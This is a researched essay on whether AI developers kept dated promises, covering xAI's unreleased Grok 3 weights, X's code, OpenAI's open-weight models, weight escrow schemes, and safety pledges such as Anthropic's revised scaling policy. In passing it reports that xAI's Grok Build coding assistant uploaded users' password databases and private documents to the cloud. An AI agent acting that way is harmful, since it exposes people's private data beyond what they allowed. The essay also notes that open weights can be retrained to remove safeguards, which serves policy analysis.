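In August 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI would open its Grok 3 model in about six months, a much shorter wait than software companies usually write into a license. The six months ended in February 2026, and as of December 5 there is no sign that xAI has published the model. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice before publishing it.

The next table lists these promises and several others. The last entry is a release for which no advance date is known. xAI has owned X, formerly Twitter, since March 2025, and Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

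| Promise | Due | What appeared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, February 2023: Twitter's algorithm open source next week | Early March 2023 | Part of the code on March 31, 2023 (AGPL) | Kept late, on changed terms |
| Musk, March 11, 2024: Grok open source this week | March 17, 2024 | Base model on March 17, 2024 (Apache 2.0) | Kept on time |
| Altman, March 31, 2025: an open-weight model "in the coming months" | No exact date | Two models on August 5, 2025 (Apache 2.0) | Kept on time |
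| Musk, August 6, 2025: Grok 2 open source next week | Mid-August 2025 | Weights on August 23, 2025 (xAI's own license) | Kept late, on changed terms |
| Musk, August 23, 2025: Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months" | About February 23, 2026 | Nothing known | Broken |
| Musk, January 10, 2026: the code behind X's feed within seven days | January 17, 2026 | Most of the code, in the second half of January (Apache 2.0) | Kept on changed terms |
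| Musk, January 10, 2026: an update of that code every four weeks | From February 14, 2026 | One update by mid-July, when six were due | Broken |
| Musk, July 2026: X's entire codebase, "with no exceptions" | End of August 2026 | Nothing known beyond the feed code (no license named) | Broken |
| Moonshot: weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | No date known | Weights on November 4, 2026 | No dated promise to judge |

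### Grok 1, Grok 2.5 and Grok 3

xAI kept its first promise in six days, according to Rudra (2026), in *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*, a review of Musk's record. It published the base model of Grok 1, the version from before the extra training that produces a chatbot.

xAI released Grok 2.5 about a week later than promised. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, lists the model's size as about 500 gigabytes and specifies eight powerful graphics processors to run it. Musk announced that the model was "now open source", but its license is restrictive and revocable.

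In the same post, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, Musk wrote that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months." He had just used "open source" for a license that isn't open source, so it was never clear what terms he had in mind for Grok 3. Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reported the timing as "within the next six months", which is stricter than what Musk wrote. Even a generous reading of "about 6 months" as nine months would have ended on May 23, 2026.

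In early February 2026, an X user asked Musk whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes" without giving a new date. He was only repeating his earlier pledge, although TechBriefly wrote that his answer "fulfills a pledge".

xAI then stopped selling the model. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists Grok 3 among eight models that the company was removing from its programming interface. Programs that ask for Grok 3 now get an answer from Grok 4.3 instead. The notice doesn't mention a download.

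Rudra found no Grok 3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in mid-July. On August 23, the most popular GitHub repositories of SpaceXAI, xAI's name on that site since SpaceX bought it, included Grok 1 but not Grok 3. The GitHub list is weak evidence, since xAI had put the Grok 2.5 weights on Hugging Face. An independent listing, *Grok 3 (retired)*, still gave the license as proprietary on September 8. None of this covers the last three months, but people had been waiting for the model for most of the year, and a release would have been hard to miss.

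Grok 3's retirement makes the delay in opening it harder to explain. TechBriefly describes a pattern in which xAI opens an older model once the newer one is stable. By May 2026, xAI had retired Grok 3, the first version of Grok 4 and several faster variants, so it had no Grok 3 sales left to protect. It may have wanted to keep secret the techniques that its current models still use, but it is not known to have given a reason. Customers who had built a product on Grok 3 and expected to run their own copy from February had lost access to the hosted model by mid-May and had to accept Grok 4.3 or another model.

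### X's code

Musk was making promises about X's code before he founded xAI. *Elon Musk says he'll open-source Twitter's algorithm* (Meyer, 2023) reported on February 23 that he had promised to release the code the following week. Twitter published part of it on March 31. Fortune (2023) found that even skilled programmers could make little sense of the files, which left out important information and didn't show how the company used them. Many readers focused on a label called "author_is_republican" but couldn't tell what it was for.

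In January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's current feed code within seven days. BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* dates the release to January 17, exactly on time, while TechBriefly puts it in late January. The code contains the formula that scores each post, but not the numbers that determine how much a predicted reply or block counts, so readers can't tell which of two posts X would rank higher. X's documentation describes the published ranking model as "representative of the model used internally", so it isn't quite the one X runs. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release was of little use for understanding how X works.

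Musk had also promised an update with developer notes every four weeks. The first came in May, after three or four due dates had passed. Rudra counts this promise as kept, which is generous, because six updates were due by the time of the July review and Rudra mentions only one.

The broadest promise followed a scandal over Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant. Users had discovered that it could upload whole folders from their computers to xAI's cloud storage, and one reported that it had uploaded a password database and private documents. On July 15, 2026, xAI published the assistant's code under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, presumed that xAI did this to regain trust. xAI is not known to have announced the release beforehand.

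The same day, Musk wrote that X would open its entire codebase, "with no exceptions", after it finished a review for security vulnerabilities. He also promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the published code was the code X runs, which would address one of the main complaints about the January release. Hall (2026), in *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase*, noted that Musk had not named a license and suspected that it might be source-available. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*, noted that Musk had given no timeline.

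On July 25, Musk said all of X's code would be open in August and subject to outside audit, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). At that point, X had not announced a license, a repository or an auditor. On August 23, SpaceXAI's popular repositories included the feed code and Grok Build but not the rest of X, and no later release is known.

The security review is a reasonable precaution. IT之家 noted that a live platform's code may reveal its defenses, and that attackers could exploit any flaws X had not yet fixed. Willison counted 844,530 lines in Grok Build, a single tool for programmers, and a social network with messaging, advertising and moderation probably has many times more. Six weeks was never a realistic schedule for reviewing all of that code, and Musk could have known this in July.

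Musk has done best with dates a few days away. All four of his promises due within about two weeks led to a release, although one came almost a month late and three delivered less than he had announced. He has kept none of the three with later deadlines. A company that announces a release for next week has probably done most of the work already, but over six months its priorities can change. Its owner can change too, as xAI's did a few weeks before Grok 3 was due. These are only seven promises by one person, so other developers may well do better.

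### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI kept a vaguer promise. On March 31, 2025, Sam Altman announced an open-weight model "in the coming months". On June 10 he wrote that it would come later in the summer but not in June. On July 11 he postponed a launch planned for the following week, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and didn't know how much. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5.

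OpenAI's promise counts as "kept on time" because four months fits "the coming months" and August 5 is still summer, though the vague wording made it easy to keep. OpenAI had missed its own internal targets, but the public learned of the July target only when Altman abandoned it. Altman announced each delay and gave a reason, which xAI is not known to have done for Grok 3.

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. To test this risk, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that even these copies stayed below the level it classes as high risk.

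Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and the weights became public twelve days later, on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It is unclear whether Moonshot had announced that date in advance. If it had, the release was on time. If not, Moonshot resembles id Software, which regularly released old source code without committing to a schedule. Moonshot did better in one respect, because its model was still current when the weights came out.

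### Why withheld weights cannot open themselves

MariaDB didn't have to do anything when MaxScale 2.1 became GPL software in 2019, because users already had the code and its license named the date. Grok 3's users only sent text to xAI's servers and received text back, so xAI would have to publish the model for them to have it.

If xAI had signed a document in August 2025 giving everyone Apache 2.0 rights to Grok 3 from February 23, 2026, the license would have taken effect that day. But nobody could have used it until xAI uploaded the files.

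A customer could ask a court to order the upload, but would face the same problems as users of Elasticsearch and Redis, mainly proving reasonable reliance on a free public statement. xAI could also dispute what date "about 6 months" meant and what license "open source" required.

A developer can solve the problem by publishing the weights on the first day under a restrictive license with a conversion date, as the Business Source License does for code. Moonshot could have done this with Kimi K3, whose weights people already have. For Grok 3, it would have meant publishing the weights of xAI's best model in February 2025, while the company was selling access to it. Competitors could have studied the weights immediately, and a firm that broke the license by running the model privately would have been hard to catch. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret until the date has to leave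 them with someone else or find another way to ensure the release happens without its help.

### Leaving the weights with a third party

In a source code escrow, a software supplier leaves its code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI developer could similarly leave a model's files with an agent, who would release them to everyone on a set date. No AI developer is known to have done this.

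Besides the weights, the deposit would have to include the code that runs the model, instructions for using it, and a public license that the developer has signed in advance, to take effect on the release date. The developer would need to sign it because the agent doesn't own the copyright, if there is one. Someone outside the company should also have a contractual right to insist on the release, as KDE has with Qt. Otherwise the developer and the agent could agree to cancel it.

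The agent must also check that it has received the right model. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can later prove that the released file is the one the developer deposited, but not that the deposited file was Grok 3. To test that, the agent could send the same questions to the deposited copy and the paid service and compare the answers. Both would vary their wording at random, so the agent would need many questions or, better, the probabilities that each copy assigns to possible next words.

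This test works only while the developer still sells the model. For Grok 3, it became impossible on May 15, 2026, when xAI began answering requests for that model with Grok 4.3. A deposit made after a broken promise would therefore be much less trustworthy than one made at the start.

The developer could also publish the weights immediately in encrypted form and deposit only the key. Several trustees can share the key so that no single one can open the model, using a method from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). To require three trustees out of five, the developer hides the key *k* in a formula

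*f(x) = k + ax + bx²*

where *a* and *b* are random numbers, and gives the first trustee *f(1)*, the second *f(2)* and so on. All results are remainders after division by a prime number. Three values are enough to work out the formula, and with it *k*. Two values fit every possible key equally well, so two trustees together learn nothing.

If the key is 7, *a* is 3, *b* is 2 and the prime is 11, the first three trustees receive 1, 10 and 1. Together they can calculate 3*f(1)* − 3*f(2)* + *f(3)*, which is −26, and add 33 to bring it back into the range from 0 to 10, which gives the key, 7. A real key would be a number of about 77 digits. With five trustees, any three can open the model early if they are dishonest or block its release if they are absent, but two can't do either.

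In *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed a method that doesn't need trustees, which locks a key behind a calculation that takes a known number of steps. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number *n*, and repeats this *t* times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't speed up the work. The person who sets the puzzle knows the two primes that multiply to make *n*, and can use them to calculate the answer without going through all *t* steps.

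A time-lock puzzle requires no further action by the developer, although somebody has to run the calculation. The date it will be solved is hard to predict. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle meant to last about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. A puzzle designed to hold Grok 3 for six months might have opened well before or after February 2026, depending on who tried to solve it and with what hardware.

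### Theft and misuse

Any escrow deposit creates another target for thieves. The Grok 2.5 files would fit on a portable drive, and an escrow agent is unlikely to guard them as well as a company whose business depends on them. If the developer publishes the model in six months as promised, a thief gets it at most six months early, which limits the harm to the public but perhaps not to the developer's sales. The harm is greater if the developer later decides that the model is too dangerous to publish. Publishing the files in encrypted form and splitting the key among several holders reduces the risk of theft by one insider. But anyone can then keep the encrypted files permanently, so deleting the agent's copy would not help if the key leaked.

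Misuse is a more serious objection to automatic release. A developer that deposits a model at launch sets the release date before it knows everything the model can do and before other people have found ways to abuse it. An automatic release in mid-July 2025 would have prevented OpenAI from taking extra weeks to test its model first. The tests turned out well, but a time-lock puzzle would have opened regardless of the results.

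The contract could allow the agent to delay a release for safety reasons. If the developer alone decides when to use this exception, the deposit binds it little more than a public statement would, because a company can always find a risk when it would rather not publish. An independent panel could decide instead, give its reasons in public and grant one extension of fixed length. With a 90-day limit, Grok 3's release could have moved from February 23 to May 24, 2026, at the latest. However, a strict limit could force the release of a dangerous model. The agent should not publish on day 90 if the panel found on day 89 that the model gave real help to people building biological weapons.

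So the panel would need the power to stop a release permanently, and outsiders would have to trust its judgment. The panel might reasonably ask for strong evidence before blocking an old model. By July 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3, a far newer model than Grok 3, so publishing Grok 3 would probably have given criminals little that they couldn't already get. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer's newest model, which may be able to do things that no public model can.

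A developer could reduce most of these risks by depositing a model's files shortly before retiring it and setting a release date soon afterward. The agent could still compare the files with the paid service. The developer would have few sales left to lose and a long record of how people had misused the model. When xAI retired Grok 3, it had more than a year of such experience.

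## Dated AI safety pledges and how they have been kept

Safety pledges are harder to check than promises to release a model. Anyone could see that xAI had not published Grok 3, but in most safety pledges a company promises to do something internally, such as guard a model's files, or to refrain from something, such as training a stronger model before its safeguards are ready. Outsiders often have to rely on the company's own account of whether it kept the pledge.

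### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, sharing information about risks, security, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting and research. They had no deadline, but the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

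In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They looked for public evidence up to December 31, 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator where its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

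The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect the weights of their unreleased models, which had three indicators. They averaged 17% on it, and eleven of them scored zero.

A score of zero may mean only that a company did not disclose its practices. Wang and colleagues did not count leaks or press reports, and they gave a zero both to companies that published nothing and to companies that published too little. Yet only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well also has a good reason not to describe its defenses, because the details could help a thief.

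Some companies scored zero on promises that barely applied to them. Several signatories mostly don't develop their own models, and the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one had promised very little. Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

High scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for work it was already doing. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to show what they changed. The scores are a good measure of how much each company disclosed but can't show how many commitments it kept.

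The White House obtained new promises on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". It is too early to judge whether the firms have kept their promises. The independent audits could supply the evidence that the 2023 commitments lacked, but only if the auditors publish what they find.

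### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which a risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

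Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a document. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit began, so they had little left to do. The deadline seems to have had more effect on the others. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and Amazon published its framework on the opening day.

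xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future systems that it was not yet developing. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took until August 20, 2025. The February promise therefore counts as "kept on changed terms" and the three-month promise as "kept late".

METR did not list the other six original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. Some may have had general safety policies that METR did not count, or have published a framework since. Any of the six that had no such document by February 2025 broke the promise.

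At least nine of the 16 companies published a finished framework on time, which is a good record for an unenforceable promise. But writing a framework is a small burden compared with what a company might have to give up to keep its promise not to build a dangerous model, and that promise had no date.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research program on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by that day to the problem over the next four years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike would lead a new "Superalignment" team.

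Both had resigned by mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

This doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the four years don't end until July 2027. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have to give the program 20 units by the deadline, but it could supply five a year or all 20 in the last month. The pledge also became less demanding as the company grew. If OpenAI's supply has since reached 1,000 units, the same 20 units are only 2% of it.

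In August 2024, Altman also described the pledge differently, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Those efforts could include testing products and filtering harmful requests, which is much broader than research on controlling superhuman systems. But Altman did not limit the pledge to the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the 20% might apply to a far larger total.

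The original pledge is not due until July 5, 2027. OpenAI has grown so much that it may well have spent the promised amount already. It is not known to have published figures that would show this, and without them outsiders won't be able to tell at the deadline either.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied levels of protection to levels of AI capability rather than to dates. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger defenses against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

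Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. These are the changes that matter most here:

| Version | In force from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Anthropic must pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Longest gap between rounds of tests extended from three months to six |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
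| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Commitment to pause removed |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Current version, still without a commitment to pause alone |

Two of the earlier changes eased requirements that Anthropic had missed or was about to face. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It says the extra days produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it narrowed the list of attackers that its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

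Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite, the first being that capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish.

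Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that it doubted it could meet the highest requirements by itself. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which described the strongest of its proposed security levels as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part.

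Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It does promise to follow them in some situations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

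Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. The company is not known to have trained a model that the old policy barred, and it had called the policy a living document that it would revise. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, also found in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

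"Withdrawn for future versions" is therefore the closest label, but it understates the change. Users of MaxScale 24.02 kept their conversion date when MariaDB dropped the Business Source License, but nobody can still hold Anthropic to the commitment to pause in version 2.2 of its policy. The only exception mentioned in the first version was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic could have foreseen ordinary competition in 2023, just as Elastic knew about Amazon when it wrote "we never will".

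### Anthropic decides that it has reached a threshold

The change had a practical effect within nine months. One threshold in the current policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

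*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In a safety document published a day earlier for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but only someone with Anthropic's internal data could have made either judgment.

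Version 2.1 had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, which would have required Anthropic to put stronger safeguards in place or pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behavior and risk reports that an outside expert will review. It also recommends much stronger security for the industry as a whole, but its plans do not include a pause.

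A company that decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold does not always decide in its own favor. Here Anthropic acted on a forecast when it could have waited for clearer evidence from its current models. But admitting that it had reached the threshold was also much less burdensome than it would have been a year earlier.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Version 3.0 introduced Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, many with dates. The company says it will grade itself on these goals but that they are not hard commitments.

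Anthropic reached one of its dated goals early. It wanted to have an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic had started with only "moderate confidence" that it would solve this research problem.

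A less demanding Anthropic goal was to produce an internal report on whether different rules for storing data would improve its safeguards. Staff sent the report to the company's leaders on March 29, 2026, and the company then gave itself six weeks to publish a follow-up goal or announce that there would not be one (Anthropic, 2026). This kept the promise, but completing a report that outsiders can't read is weak evidence of safer models.

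Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The deadline is close but has not yet passed.

### The delay to January and the 14-day wait

Anthropic has also begun to make new promises of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), the company's chief executive argued that AI developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

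Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, or how reliably they act as intended. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

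Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step.

Neither pledge is due yet. Anthropic would break the first by starting the pretraining run before January. The second will apply when the company next finishes a model that advances the frontier, but Anthropic decides which models qualify and can end an experiment at any time.

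Several critics consider the pledges too small to matter much. Häggström assumed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and calculated that six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. That estimate is generous in one respect, because it assumes that research makes no progress during the waits, when researchers can in fact keep using the previous model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research would continue. The 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar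 work by about four.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the same forecasting model as Lifland, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's estimate. All these numbers depend on assumptions about a kind of progress that nobody has observed. The estimated effects are small because the older AI model is only slightly worse than the new one.

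It is also hard to know whether the pretraining delay is a sacrifice. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another answered that employees would expose a fake pause. They might, since Anthropic has a policy that protects staff who report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but an employee would have to notice the problem and be willing to report it.

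Anthropic has made a third pledge that outsiders can check more easily. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures catch up. Outsiders would notice a release, but they couldn't see whether the measures had caught up.

### Granting a right and promising restraint

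Users of a Business Source License program gain a right on its Change Date, but a pledge of restraint gives outsiders no comparable right. Suppose Anthropic started pretraining its next model on December 20, earlier than it had pledged. No user's permissions would change. Someone outside the company would have to find out, persuade a court that Anthropic had owed the promise to them in particular, and then show how the early start had harmed them. A judge might order the company to stop, but could not undo the training already done.

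A promise not to train a model can never be self-executing, since the company has to keep complying with it every day. A promise not to use a legal right, such as Oracle's undertaking to MySQL storage engine vendors, works much like a license. A promise of restraint has this effect only when it covers something the company might do to the recipient, such as suing them.

Another problem is that Anthropic decides when its models are dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas a Change Date arrives whatever MariaDB thinks. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but "They decide what is a good argument." In an extreme case, Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which makes the company's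 own belief the trigger.

A company can hand some of this judgment to others. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could notice if a training run started early. Its current policy also gives its oversight trust a say in who reviews its risk reports. These people can find and report a breach, but they are not known to have the power to prevent one. An outside body could prevent a breach only if it controlled something the company can't train without, such as its computers, and no AI developer is known to have agreed to such an arrangement.

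### The case for pledges that can change

Anthropic defends its revisions first by pointing to how little anyone knew in 2023, when language models were mostly chat programs and the company was writing rules for systems that did not exist yet. Its strict three-month limit on tests encouraged rushed testing, and some of its thresholds proved impossible to measure cleanly.

A company that can't change a rule is also tempted to reinterpret it. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it chose to remove the commitment openly. It publishes every version of the policy, and marked-up comparisons for most of them, so critics can see what changed. Elastic disclosed less when it added a footnote to an old web page.

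Competition is the strongest argument against stopping alone. If a careful company stops and its rivals continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. A reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks, for example, that things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if a rival does.

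The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on two numbers that the company chooses, and every competing company has a reason to think it is the careful one. Häggström rejects the reasoning and argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. A simpler objection is that people valued the pause commitment because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company and it would otherwise choose to continue.

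A company can make a pledge revisable without keeping sole control over the revisions. The owners of Qt have renegotiated their agreement with KDE several times since 1998, but KDE had to sign each change. Anthropic could similarly have required an outside body's consent for changes to its pause commitment. This would have let it correct mistakes while preventing it from releasing itself from the commitment on its own.

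### What the law now enforces

No known law requires a company to keep the White House, Seoul or OpenAI pledges, but three laws now require large AI developers to do some of the same things. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped shape those laws.

| Law | Main duty | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
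| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

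California's SB 53 comes closest to making a pledge legally binding. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue writes its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. If the framework included a 14-day wait, the developer would violate the law by using the model on the fifth day.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law holds the developer to its current promises but does not stop it from weakening them later. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

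Whether SB 53 requires Anthropic to keep a promise also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic meets SB 53's requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy or in an essay by Amodei probably falls outside the law's duty to comply. Amodei hopes to formalize the new steps over time, but Anthropic is not known to have added the 14-day wait to its compliance framework.

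The EU's law gives a regulator more power over the model itself. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, but companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, still have to obey the law. The power to withdraw a model covers its availability in the EU, not whether a company may train the next one.

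Anthropic's stock market listing gave it a strong reason to be accurate when it announced that it had reached its research threshold, because US investors can sue over materially false statements in public offering documents. But this liability doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep a policy that it has truthfully described as voluntary.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose some of the restraint that Anthropic says it can't promise alone. His proposal would bar developers from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The government could also block the training or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second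 Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under such a law, Anthropic could no longer end the waiting period by revising a document, and its American competitors would have to wait too.
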